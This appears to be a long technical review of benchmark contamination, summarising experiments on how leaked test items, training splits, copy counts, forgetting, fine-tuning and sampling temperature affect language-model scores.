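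Part of the reason is probably that the models in the LoRA experiment learned a method. Solving any of the mysteries means checking the same few things, such as a suspect's means, motive and opportunity, and Claude's reasoning showed how to do that. When the researchers used reasoning from GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model, accuracy reached about 82% instead of 87%. The method doesn't seem to have made Olmo 3 better at mysteries in general. On TrueDetective, a different set of detective puzzles, it scored 28.3% before fine-tuning and 27.7% after. That is weak evidence, though, because guessing would score about 24%, and a modest improvement won't show up on a test that is far too hard for the model.

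On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, the same kind of training raised accuracy from 46.4% to 63.0% on seen problems but only to 48.8% on unseen ones. Fine-tuning on text that resembled MBPP problems but didn't duplicate them also gave 48.8%, so the exact copies probably taught the model little beyond the leaked answers. Training on rewritten versions gave 55.1% on seen problems and 53.6% on unseen ones, so the score would start higher than with exact copies and rise more slowly as the leaked share grows. At a 20% share, the formula gives 53.9% for rewritten problems and 51.6% for exact copies, but at 100% it gives 55.1% and 63.0%.

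Results on ZebraLogic fell between those on the other two benchmarks. Training on exact copies of the logic puzzles raised accuracy from 36.9% to 48.4% on the seen half and 43.4% on the unseen half. These figures are harder to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the benchmark, so many of the "unseen" puzzles weren't new to it. Training on rewritten puzzles barely helped, and changing the order of the clues, the categories and the wording all at once lowered accuracy by more than eight points on both halves. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that these changes made the training puzzles too different from the test.

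### A leak of images and text

The experiments above all use text alone. Song, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, leaked test items to LLaVA-1.5-7B, which takes both images and text as input, by adding them to its instruction-training data. They added either 1,340 multiple-choice science questions from the ScienceQA test set or 1,000 captioned images from NoCaps, where the model had to fill in a missing word in each caption.

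Leaking the whole sample late in that training raised accuracy from 61.4% to 70.2% on ScienceQA and from 33.0% to 38.7% on NoCaps. The timing of the leak made little difference on ScienceQA, where the model scored 71.5% after an early leak and 69.4% after one in the middle. The researchers then repeated the late leak with 10% and 50% of the items. On both benchmarks, scores were higher with 50% leaked than with 10%, and highest with 100%.

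The direction is therefore the same as for text, but the shape of the curve is hard to judge from three levels and such a small total effect. Even after training on every ScienceQA question in the sample, the model got almost 30% of them wrong. If a 10% leak helped only with the leaked questions, and at the same rate as the full leak, it would add 0.9 points, or about 12 correct answers out of 1,340. Ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide a change of that size.

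Song and colleagues also tested the models on altered items to get some idea of what they had learned. For ScienceQA, they changed the order of the answer options. The model with the full late leak then scored 66.9%, against 61.5% for the clean model, so it kept 5.4 of its 8.8 points of inflation. It seems to have learned something about the answers themselves as well as their positions. For NoCaps, they translated the captions into Chinese and back into English, which changed much of the wording but kept most of the meaning. The contaminated model scored 32.6% and the clean one 32.1%, so almost all of the gain on NoCaps depended on the captions' original wording. On both benchmarks, the drop in score from original to altered items grew as more of the test set leaked.

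## What changes when the benchmark's training data is also included?

A leaked test adds much less to a model's score when the model has also trained on the benchmark's training split. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a full test leak raised macro F1 by an average of 25.0 points when the models had not trained on that split, but by 7.9 points when they had trained on all of it.

The test-only gain, δ1, mixes the effect of seeing the answers with the effect of practising the task. The added test gain, δ2, is meant to exclude the effect of practice by giving both models the training split.

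### How the added gain falls

The table gives δ2 in points of macro F1 on the original benchmarks, averaged over eight models. Every row has the whole test set leaked. The 0% row is δ1 after a full test leak, which equals δ2 with no training items.

| Share of training split | Emotion | Irony | Stance | MRPC | RTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.31 | 41.98 | 32.71 | 21.68 | 15.08 | 24.95 |
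| 20% | 10.51 | 15.87 | 11.43 | 11.77 | 10.95 | 12.10 |
| 40% | 7.99 | 11.00 | 10.10 | 9.69 | 9.08 | 9.57 |
| 60% | 7.39 | 10.77 | 9.20 | 9.02 | 9.85 | 9.25 |
| 80% | 6.29 | 10.11 | 9.74 | 8.06 | 7.92 | 8.42 |
| 100% | 6.55 | 8.71 | 8.73 | 8.11 | 7.24 | 7.87 |

Adding the first fifth of the training split, about 500 to 800 examples depending on the task, halves the average gain. Adding the other four fifths reduces it by only another 4.2 points. Beyond 40%, the changes are small and the gain sometimes rises, as on RTE between 40% and 60%. Without repeated runs, differences of less than a point on a single task could easily be chance.

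When both splits are included in full, the results for individual models show how much of δ1 can come from practice. Llama3-8B gained 18.95 points by δ1 and 6.84 by δ2, while Qwen2.5-14B gained 17.45 and 7.19, so Llama looks more affected by the leak on δ1 and Qwen on δ2. Llama2-13B had the largest δ1 of the eight models, at 31.16, but its δ2 of 7.07 was slightly below average. It also had the lowest score before fine-tuning, so it had the most to learn about the tasks and could have learned most of that from the training split.

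### Why does the added gain fall?

Zhao and colleagues think that models with more training data learn the task mainly from that, so less of the gain from the test items comes from practice at the task. If so, δ2 measures contamination more precisely as the training share rises. They take the downward trend as confirmation that δ2 isolates the effect of the leak.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation. δ2 fell fastest on irony and stance, where including a fifth of the training split removed more than half of the gain. On both tasks, a small test leak had already produced most of the final gain, and on irony much of that early gain came from tweets the models hadn't trained on. The models were clearly learning the irony task from the test items, as well as the answers, and they could have learned it from training items instead.

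But δ2 would fall even if the model learned nothing from the test items except their answers. Suppose a model scores 60% before training on the benchmark's training split and 80% after, and that a full leak lets it recall every test answer in either case. The leak then adds 40 points to the first score but only 20 to the second, because the model had fewer wrong answers left to correct after training on the split.

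This shrinking room for improvement could account for the whole fall in Zhao and colleagues' results. Averaged over models and tasks, the score rose from 68.4 before fine-tuning to 90.9 after a full test leak, closing 71% of the gap to 100. (These figures come from the single-model results, whose average gains of 22.5 and 7.6 are slightly lower than those in the sweep.) The paper gives δ2 but not the two scores used to calculate it. If adding the training split didn't lower the contaminated models' average, that average was between 90.9 and 100, and the clean models' average was 7.6 points lower, between 83.3 and 92.4.

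If the leak closed 71% of the remaining gap for these practised models too, δ2 would be between 5.4 and 11.9 points, a range that includes the measured 7.6. Under this rule, the smaller gap explains at least 10.6 of the 14.9 points by which the gain fell, and perhaps all of them. The rule is only an assumption, but under it, publishing the missing P_train scores would narrow the range to a single figure.

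Dilution could also contribute, because the test items become a smaller part of the training mix as the training share rises. On emotion, the 1,421 test tweets make up 69% of the mix when the training share is 20% and 30% when it is 100%. On RTE, the test items go from 36% of the mix to 10%. The model still trains on each test item three times, but it makes many more updates on other examples in between, which may weaken its memory of the test answers.

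A model can still recall leaked answers when they are diluted with other training data. In the murder-mystery experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, Qwen3-8B learned almost all of the leaked answers, although the copies made up only 5% of its training data. But it needed ten epochs, and a diluted leak might have a weaker effect in the three epochs Zhao and colleagues used. δ2 at the full training share is slightly higher on RTE than on emotion, although test items make up a much smaller part of the RTE mix. This is only weak evidence against a weaker effect, because the two tasks also differ in difficulty, text length and batch size.

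Practice on the training split most likely caused most of the change, both by replacing practice on the test items and by leaving fewer errors to correct. Dilution probably had a smaller effect, but the sweep doesn't rule out a larger one.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could separate these effects by leaking only half of the test and keeping the size of the training mix fixed. On emotion, every model would train on 3,967 examples per epoch, with 710 leaked test tweets and 3,257 examples drawn from training tweets and general instructions. As the share of the training split included rose from 0% to 100%, training tweets would replace the instructions. In each control run, 710 general instructions would replace the leaked tweets.

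*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses the same principle to study repeated maths data. It fixes the fraction of maths in the mix and varies how much of that maths is unique. Otherwise, repeating a fixed set of maths texts more often would also leave less room for web text, and the effects of the two changes would be hard to tell apart. With the fraction fixed, using the maths texts once, twice or four times made little difference to how well the models predicted scientific papers and news.

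In the emotion experiment, leaked tweets would make up 18% of the mix in every contaminated run, so dilution couldn't cause a fall in the gain. To measure dilution, the researchers could keep the training share at 20% and vary the number of general instructions. Without instructions, the leaked tweets would make up 52% of the mix. If the gain on the leaked tweets were about the same at 52% as at 18%, dilution would not matter much.

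Scoring the seen and unseen halves of the test separately would show how much of the improvement came from practice on the task and how much from recall. An improvement over the control on the unseen half has to come from practice, and any extra improvement on the seen half is mostly recall. If Zhao and colleagues are right, the gain on unseen tweets should be large at first and shrink towards zero as the training share rises.

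The remaining problem is that the seen half has less room for improvement as the training share grows. Researchers could avoid this by looking only at leaked tweets that the control models get wrong at every training share, since the room for improvement on those tweets stays the same. If the leak corrected the same fraction of them at every share, recall would be constant, and any fall in the gain on the whole seen half would come from the other tweets, which models trained on the benchmark's training data could already classify. Researchers should choose the hard tweets with one set of control runs and measure the effect with another, because otherwise they would include some tweets that the controls missed only by chance.

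### What training data does without a test leak

Training on a benchmark's training split can also raise the test score by itself. Song and colleagues added 2,000 ScienceQA training questions to the instruction data of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model that takes both images and text. Accuracy on the test set rose from 61.4% to 64.3%, about 39 more right answers. With the answer options in a different order, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 63.8%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the original order. Leaking only 1,340 test questions late in training had added 8.8 points, about three times as much, presumably because the training questions contained none of the test answers.

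The result for captions was less clear. LLaVA's usual training data already includes the training captions from COCO, a large set of captioned photographs, so Song and colleagues trained another version without them. On captions from the separate validation set, the usual version filled in the missing word correctly 38.1% of the time, and the version without COCO captions did so 32.5% of the time. After the captions were translated into Chinese and back, the scores were 34.9% and 31.9%. Almost half of the 5.6-point advantage disappeared when the wording changed, even though the added training data came from a different split.

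A likely reason is that the model had learned how COCO's annotators write, and the translation removed some of their habits. So a drop in score on reworded items does not prove that a model has memorised them. The version without COCO captions also trained on less data overall, which is a weakness of the experiment.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) avoids that problem by changing the mix of training data while keeping the amount of training fixed. It examines Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, each for about 1,300 steps and with a different share of data from the site. They tested the resulting models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. GPT-4o judged the answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

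| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on MMLU, which tests academic knowledge, fell slightly. Most of the gain came with the first 30%, much as the first fifth of a training split had most of the effect on δ2. A rise of 26 points is too large to dismiss, though three training runs are too few to establish the shape of a curve.

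Some of it may come from repeated prompts. The same paper found that 7.3% of the Arena prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. Training on Arena data is therefore mostly practice on similar prompts, but the data may also include some of the test prompts themselves. The same can be true of a published training split if its makers didn't remove near-duplicates.

Training data has to resemble the task to help, and text on a similar subject may not help at all. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the documents in its training data that were closest in meaning to the MuSR murder mysteries but didn't duplicate them. Accuracy went from 66.0% to 68.6% with documents from one part of the data, and to 65.3% with documents from another. The same procedure for ZebraLogic, the test of logic-grid puzzles, lowered accuracy from 36.9% to 22.9%.

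### Training on the test task

Developers can prepare a model for a benchmark without using the benchmark's own training split. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call it "training on the test task" whenever developers use knowledge about a benchmark's tasks to choose training data. Examples include adding question-and-answer data to pretraining, or testing several mixtures of web text and keeping the one that gives the best benchmark scores. They consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, unlike training on the test itself.

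Developers can prepare a model for a benchmark very directly. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, then trains a classifier to select more documents like the highest-ranked ones. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the developers of the open models SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 included training data for both GSM8K, the arithmetic benchmark, and IFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions.

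To find out how much this affects comparisons, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 models that had been through pretraining only. They fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε,

where A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, α sets how fast accuracy rises with computing power, and ε is noise. The number of interest is θ, the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same computing power. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

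The researchers then trained every model on the same practice questions. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 maths problems. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on each benchmark, a difference that was not statistically significant. Older models gained far more from this training, probably because newer models had already been trained on plenty of similar questions.

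Leaked answers could also have given the newer models their lead, so the researchers changed the format of two other benchmarks. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, usually check which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. In that format, newer and older models did about equally well. When the researchers listed the options with letters and asked for the right one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC-Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Skill at multiple-choice questions explains this lead better than memorised answers do, because the lead appears only when the benchmarks switch to an unfamiliar format.

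The equal scores after fine-tuning show that the older models could catch up with the newer ones using very little compute compared with pretraining. The older models may still have been worse at maths before fine-tuning, because the 600,000 problems may have taught them skills that the newer models already had.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) turned this adjustment into a general method in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned 61 models on the training split of each of 24 benchmarks, including RTE and MRPC, and then ranked them by their scores (P_train instead of P_zero, in Zhao and colleagues' notation). This raised the average agreement between rankings on different benchmarks, measured by Kendall's τ, from 0.52 to 0.76, where 1 means two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks put a given pair of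 models in the same order 88% of the time, up from 76%.

However, the choice of practice material can affect the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small maths model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. δ2 has the same weakness. If the training data is a poor match for the test, the model still has much of the task to learn from the test items, and δ2 includes the gain from that practice. Zhao and colleagues' benchmarks have training splits made for the same tasks, but many others don't. MMLU's training data, for example, consists largely of reading-comprehension questions.

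Wang and Heckel's alternative needs only one labelled example. It first trains the model on that example with reinforcement learning, then on the benchmark's questions without their answers, rewarding responses that agree with the majority of the model's own attempts. In published scores, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the original by an average of 27 points. After Wang and Heckel's training, the gap almost disappeared, although a version fine-tuned on the output of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 kept some of its lead.

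Because the method trains on test questions, the model could learn something specific to those questions. To check, the researchers trained each model on 250 MATH500 problems and tested it on the other 250. Every model's accuracy was nearly the same on both halves, so the gains seem to come from training that carries over to new problems.

Giving both models the benchmark's training data doesn't remove the advantage of having seen the test answers. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, both models trained on the whole training split, and the one that also trained on the leaked test set scored 7.9 points higher. That model trained on both sets together, so the result may differ if the test set leaks into pretraining, long before the model sees the training split.

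### Learning the task and learning the answers

Learning the task and memorizing the test labels both raise the score, because scoring counts only right answers. But learning to detect irony also helps a model on new tweets of the same kind, while memorizing the labels of the 784 test tweets does not.

Whether training on a benchmark's training data makes a score misleading depends on what the score is for. Someone who wants to sort tweets by emotion benefits from a model trained to do that. Someone choosing a model to fine-tune for their own purposes should compare the candidates after equal training on the task, since an advantage from earlier training may soon disappear. If the score is supposed to represent a broader ability, such as reasoning, even real improvement on the benchmark's unseen items may not show that the ability has improved.

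Spiesberger and colleagues use "shallow generalisation" to mean that training on some of a benchmark's items improves a model's performance on the rest but not on related benchmarks. To show how far a gain extends, they recommend also reporting results on a second benchmark from the same field on which the model scores well above chance.

Their experiment with MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, shows how misleading a leaked benchmark can be. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half the problems, then also tested it on HumanEval.

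| Training | MBPP, seen half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 49.2% |
| Rewritten problems | 55.1% | 67.0% |

The untrained model's score of 46.4% is for the whole benchmark. The model trained on exact copies leads by eight points on the seen half, and anyone who had only that score would choose it, but it trails by almost 18 points on HumanEval.

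## Why can the same share produce different inflation?

When 100% of a test's questions leak, the score can rise by six points or by more than fifty. The increase also depends on how often the questions appear in the training data, the training that follows, whether the answers leaked too, and the size of the model. If the model has to write out its answers, the method used to choose each word also affects the increase.

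### The number of copies

Bordt and colleagues leaked groups of multiple-choice questions 4, 12, 36 or 144 times to models of four sizes, each pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter. The table shows how many percentage points higher each model scored on the leaked groups than on questions it had never seen.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy on unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 36 copies | 144 copies |
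|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | +5.9 | +14.7 | +38.5 | +54.2 |
| 350 million | 44.7% | +11.0 | +25.2 | +44.5 | +50.8 |
| 774 million | 49.2% | +15.6 | +32.1 | +43.8 | +46.9 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | +15.6 | +30.3 | +39.8 | +43.3 |

More copies raised every model's accuracy until it reached about 95%. With four copies, the two larger models gained far more than the smallest one. With 144 copies, the smallest model gained the most, because it started with the lowest score and all four models ended at about the same level.

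The effect of leaked copies seems to depend on the test format. In a multiple-choice test, the model only has to pick the right option, while in the MATH benchmark it has to write a solution. When Schaeffer and colleagues leaked the whole MATH test set to models of 34 to 344 million parameters, scores stayed near zero with up to 10 copies, then jumped to near the maximum at about 100.

The models had started to learn the solutions well before that. The researchers also measured test loss, or cross-entropy, which is the average of −log(p) over the tokens of the reference solutions, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Test loss fell with far fewer copies than were needed to raise the score.

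Gradual improvement on single tokens can produce a sudden jump in the score. Suppose a model picks the right next token 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. It will complete a 100-token solution without a mistake only 0.6% of the time. If it picks the right token 99.9% of the time, it will succeed in 90% of attempts.

These gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. But the clean models couldn't solve the problems either, so the experiment shows little about larger models, which might learn something from a leaked solution and use it elsewhere.

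### A scaling law for leaked copies

To compare the effect of a leak with the effect of more computing power, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve for each number of copies:

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R)).

L is the test loss, R is the number of copies, and C is the pretraining compute, roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. C₀ and α set the size of the second term and how fast it shrinks. (This α is an exponent, not the contamination share.) The second term approaches zero as compute grows, so E, called the irreducible error, is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute.

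E fell from 3.594 with no copies to 0.0347 with 316 copies. A loss of L corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−L) for the correct next token, so the estimated limit on this probability rose from 2.7% to 96.6%. Contaminated text is easier to predict because a model that has memorised a solution is almost certain how it continues. Almost every contaminated model, including those with a single copy, had a test loss below 3.594. If the curve for clean models is right, no amount of extra compute would have brought a clean model's loss that low.

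That conclusion depends on extending the curve to infinity. Each curve has three parameters fitted to at most five models, and the largest model used only about a hundred times as much compute as the smallest. Models that can solve competition problems surely predict the solutions with more than 2.7% confidence per token, although they also train on far more mathematics. The fitted limit probably describes small models trained on general web text. The measured fall in loss after one copy is better evidence, and the score did not visibly rise with it.

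### Can too many copies lower the score?

An older experiment found that repeating leaked data eventually lowers scores. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, pretrained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models on 3.3 billion tokens and added up to 20 copies of a benchmark. On SST-2 (sentiment), MMLU and SQuAD (questions about a passage), scores rose at first, then began to fall at around 10 copies. With 20 copies, some scores were lower than they were without any leak.

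This is probably not a general rule. The smallest model tested by Bordt and colleagues also had 124 million parameters and trained on a similar amount of text, about 2.5 billion tokens, but its accuracy kept rising up to 144 copies.

One reason may be that the GPT-2 models could hardly do the tasks. One copy of MMLU with answers raised accuracy from 22.9% to 23.1%, still below the 25% expected from guessing. On SST-2, where guessing gives about 50%, the clean models averaged 48.3%. Scores this close to chance can change for reasons unrelated to memorization, such as a preference for one answer letter. Bordt and colleagues scored each model by the probability it assigned to the full text of each answer, which is easier for a small model than choosing a letter.

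On news summaries, the results depended on the measure. ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with the reference, rose steadily with more copies, but an automatic rating of overall quality rose and then fell. Heavy repetition may have made the models better at reproducing the reference summaries but worse at writing in general.

Jiang and colleagues found another pattern on AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic. Leaking it hardly raised scores, and the lowest score came at three copies. They suspect that the supposedly clean training data already contained AG News articles. If so, the experiment had no true 0% level for that benchmark.

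### Fresh data and forgetting

The effect of a given number of copies also depends on how much other text the model trains on. In experiments by Bordt and colleagues, 12 copies raised the accuracy of a 124-million-parameter model by 18 points when it trained on 40 tokens per parameter. At 300 tokens per parameter, the effect was too small to detect.

Bordt and Pawelczyk found something similar with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter. Four copies added about one point, and 144 copies added 19. In the table above, a model of nearly the same size, trained on a seventh as much data per parameter, gained 16 and 43 points. The comparison is rough because the two models had different architectures and question formats, but the gap is large.

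Fresh data could weaken a leak by making the copies a smaller fraction of the training data or by giving the model more time to forget them. To study forgetting by itself, Bordt and colleagues put all the copies into one early stretch of training and then continued with clean text. After another 2.5 billion tokens, the model still scored higher on every group of leaked questions than on the held-out ones. After 12.5 billion, the researchers no longer saw a difference in accuracy, even for questions with 144 copies.

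The replication was less clear-cut. Bordt and Pawelczyk's larger model still did significantly better on questions with 144 copies after a comparable amount of further training for its size. They interpret the original experiment the same way and suggest that models may never entirely forget such a heavy leak.

Inflation also depends on what the model trains on afterwards. When Bordt and colleagues continued training repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, forgetting stopped before the effect had disappeared, so complete forgetting seems to require new text. The timing of the copies mattered too. To the researchers' surprise, models remembered questions best when the copies were spread evenly through training, even better than when most of them came near the end.

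Larger models also forget leaked data. Training OLMo-7B on four copies of four benchmarks raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the training that remained in the original run, 87% of that gain had disappeared. Accuracy on WinoGrande and ARC-Easy was no longer significantly different from the clean model's, while about two points of inflation remained on HellaSwag and PIQA. OLMo-1B, which is about a sixth the size, lost its gain along almost the same curve with about a sixth as many tokens.

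Part of the explanation is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every training step. If γ is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay, the fraction of an early update that remains after steps 1 to T is

w = (1 − γ₁λ)(1 − γ₂λ) ··· (1 − γ_Tλ).

For example, with a constant γ of 0.0003 and a λ of 0.1, each step removes 0.003% of every weight. After 100,000 steps, only about 5% of the early update remains. In four tests with different values of λ, Bordt and colleagues found that the model forgot leaked questions faster than this formula predicts.

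The researchers used the formula to estimate forgetting in models they couldn't afford to train. By the end of training, OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the data from the first 40% of its run, and Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the data from the first 10%. These estimates are heuristic, as the researchers acknowledge, because an early update also influences every later update. The Llama estimate also assumes a value for λ.

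Schaeffer and colleagues tested dilution with generated answers by training models on up to 16 times the usual amount of text while keeping the number of copies fixed. The extra text lowered the test loss of models with few or no copies and raised it for models with many. The effect changed direction at 32 copies for models with 34 million parameters, but at one copy for models with 93 million.

They conclude that larger models lose the advantage of a leak more easily. The larger models may also have gained more from the leak in the first place. If one copy lowers a large model's loss more than a small model's, diluting that copy will also raise the large model's loss more, even if both models forget at the same rate.

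### Fine-tuning after the leak

Two experiments seem to disagree about what further training does to a leak.

Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their contaminated models on the MATH training split. Fine-tuning lowered the test loss of models with fewer than 10 copies, made no difference at 10, and raised it above that. But on problems with changed numbers, it lowered the loss of the heavily contaminated models in 14 of 17 cases, by up to 2.8. The models apparently became better at predicting solutions in general but forgot particular ones, and with many copies the forgetting had the larger effect on the original test.

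In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) found that later training can bring back the effect of leaked test data. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens. They inserted five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets among the first 2 billion tokens, and trained clean versions of the models the same way but without the copies.

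In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the leak raised scores sharply at first, but the advantage over the clean version had almost disappeared by the end of the 25 billion tokens. The other models showed no consistent advantage by then either. The researchers then trained both versions on the benchmarks' training splits, which contained none of the leaked questions, using either ordinary fine-tuning or GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. A gap of more than two points reappeared in almost every case, and the largest was about four points.

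If this holds up, it matters because a developer who checked only the pretrained model would conclude that the leak had done nothing. But the gaps are small. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, and at accuracies between 20% and 80%, the paper's formula gives a margin of error of three to four points for the difference between two models, not counting random variation between training runs. A single two-point gap is therefore weak evidence, and the main evidence is that the same pattern appears in several models and on both benchmarks. For MBPP, the researchers left out the smaller models because their scores were too noisy.

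The two studies used different baselines, which helps reconcile their results. Schaeffer and colleagues compared each model with itself before and after fine-tuning. Kocyigit and Yildirim compared a contaminated model with a clean one that had the same fine-tuning. A contaminated model could get worse after fine-tuning and still score higher than the clean model.

They also measured different things. Test loss rises whenever a model assigns less probability to the exact wording of a reference solution, but accuracy depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Fine-tuning could make a model less able to reproduce the wording but still help it recall the answer, for example by teaching it the answer format the test expects.

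The size of the leak differed too. Five copies is fewer than the number at which fine-tuning began to raise the loss in the MATH experiments, so the two results don't directly conflict. But that threshold comes from much smaller models with less training data, and it might be different for a model with 4 billion parameters.

After the leak's effect on scores faded, the models may also have kept a memory of the leaked data that was too weak to change their answers until fine-tuning strengthened it. After the last leaked copy, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on about 15 more tokens per parameter, and the largest Gemma model on fewer than 6. In the forgetting experiment by Bordt and colleagues, the effect disappeared only after about 100 tokens per parameter. Nobody seems to have tested whether the effect can return after a model has trained on that much fresh text.

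After ordinary fine-tuning, the contaminated models did better on the leaked benchmarks, but their advantage on two related tests, GSMPlus and HumanEval, didn't grow. After GRPO, their advantage grew on those two tests as well, though by less than on the leaked benchmarks. Kocyigit and Yildirim think reinforcement learning turned some of the leaked material into more general ability. The HumanEval result is better evidence for this than the GSMPlus result, because GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K problems. A model that remembers the original problem may do better on the edited version without being better at arithmetic.

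### Leaks without the answers

When Zhao and colleagues leaked test items without their labels, average scores fell or barely changed. The table compares these results by task with the full leak of labelled items. Gains (δ1) are in points of macro F1. The learning rate for the labelled leak was 0.0001 on every task.

| Task | Average gain, with labels | Average gain, text only | Range over eight models, text only | Learning rate, text only |
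|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 12.0 | −0.1 | −0.5 to 0.2 | 0.00001 |
| Irony | 36.8 | 0.0 | −0.2 to 0.3 | 0.00001 |
| Stance | 29.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 to 0.2 | 0.00001 |
| MRPC | 19.6 | 0.3 | −0.1 to 1.5 | 0.00001 |
| RTE | 15.1 | −5.0 | −15.1 to −0.2 | 0.001 |

Almost all of the decline in the averages comes from RTE, where every model did worse. Ministral-8B lost 15.1 points and Llama3-8B lost 9.2. The results were erratic when the models also trained on the training split, with δ2 ranging from −10.6 to +4.3.

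The learning rate is the most likely reason. For RTE, it was ten times as high as in the labelled runs and a hundred times as high as in the text-only runs on the other tasks. Large updates on a few hundred sentence pairs could easily damage a model's ability to follow instructions. There is no obvious reason why seeing a question's text in advance would make it harder to answer.

The results on the other four tasks may be near zero because a learning rate of 0.00001 changed the models too little for them to learn the text. The experiment can't establish Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that leaking text without labels doesn't inflate scores, because the learning rate changed along with the content of the leak. Repeating the text-only runs at 0.0001 would be a simple way to test that conclusion.

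The conclusion may still be right for these tasks, because seeing a tweet without its label reveals little about whether the annotators considered it ironic.

In other tasks, the text contains more of the answer. A news article, for example, contains most of what belongs in its summary, so seeing it in pretraining could help. Jiang and colleagues compared pretraining leaks of text alone with leaks that included the answers, with three runs of each. On news summaries, one copy of the articles alone raised the ROUGE-1 score from 24.8 to 26.8, and a copy with reference summaries raised it to 28.8. On SQuAD, F1 rose from 9.1 to 9.8 with text alone and to 11.5 with answers. However, the scores of the clean summarisation models varied by 1.3 points between runs, so the two-point gain from articles alone is not certain.

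On SST-2, the text-only leak gave a higher average accuracy (54.9%) than the labelled leak (51.0%). The researchers suggest that the added prompts and labels acted as noise for such short texts. This result doesn't establish that labels do harm, because the models were close to chance and their accuracy changed a good deal with the wording of the prompt.

### Does a larger model gain more?

Zhao and colleagues report that inflation grows with model size. Their models include three pairs, each from a single developer: Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, Yi1.5 with 6 and 9 billion, and Mistral with 8 and 12 billion. In each pair, the larger model had the higher average δ1 and δ2. In the Yi1.5 pair, for example, δ2 rose from 7.7 to 10.7.

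The larger model gained more in all 24 comparisons on emotion, irony, stance and MRPC, but in only two of six on RTE. On RTE, the larger Yi model's δ1 was 9.2, less than half the smaller one's 19.6.

RTE is also the only task on which all the models trained with the same batch size. On the others, the larger models received more updates, which could explain much of the apparent effect of size. RTE differs in other ways too, including its much smaller test, so the comparison doesn't prove that batch size is the cause. But until someone repeats the other four tasks with equal batch sizes, these experiments are poor evidence that larger models are more vulnerable.

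The pretraining studies provide better evidence. When Bordt and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies added 5 points to the score of the 124-million-parameter model and 20 points to that of the 1.6-billion-parameter model. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that the effect increased between 179 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Both experiments used the same amount of training data for every model size, so the larger models had fewer tokens per parameter. Developers often train larger models on more data, which counteracts the effect of size. When the data grew in proportion to model size, as in the first table of this section, the gain from four copies stopped rising at 774 million parameters.

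Later training can change the pattern again. Kocyigit and Yildirim subtracted the gain on GSMPlus from the gain on GSM8K to estimate how much of the inflation was specific to the leaked test. After ordinary fine-tuning, this difference was larger for the larger models. After GRPO, it was smaller for the larger models, and in some cases negative. These results only hint at a trend, since each family had two model sizes and the gaps were only a few points.

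### Temperature and the length of the answer

The same trained model can also show different amounts of inflation depending on how it generates text. At a temperature of 0, a model always chooses the most likely next token. At 1, it draws tokens at random according to its learned probabilities, and higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more common.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that scores on MATH hardly changed up to a sampling temperature of about 0.56 and then fell quickly. At a temperature of 1, models trained on 1,000 copies of the test got about a fortieth of their score at 0 and did no better than uncontaminated models. One unlikely token can take a model away from a memorised solution, and a model that can't do the mathematics can't recover.

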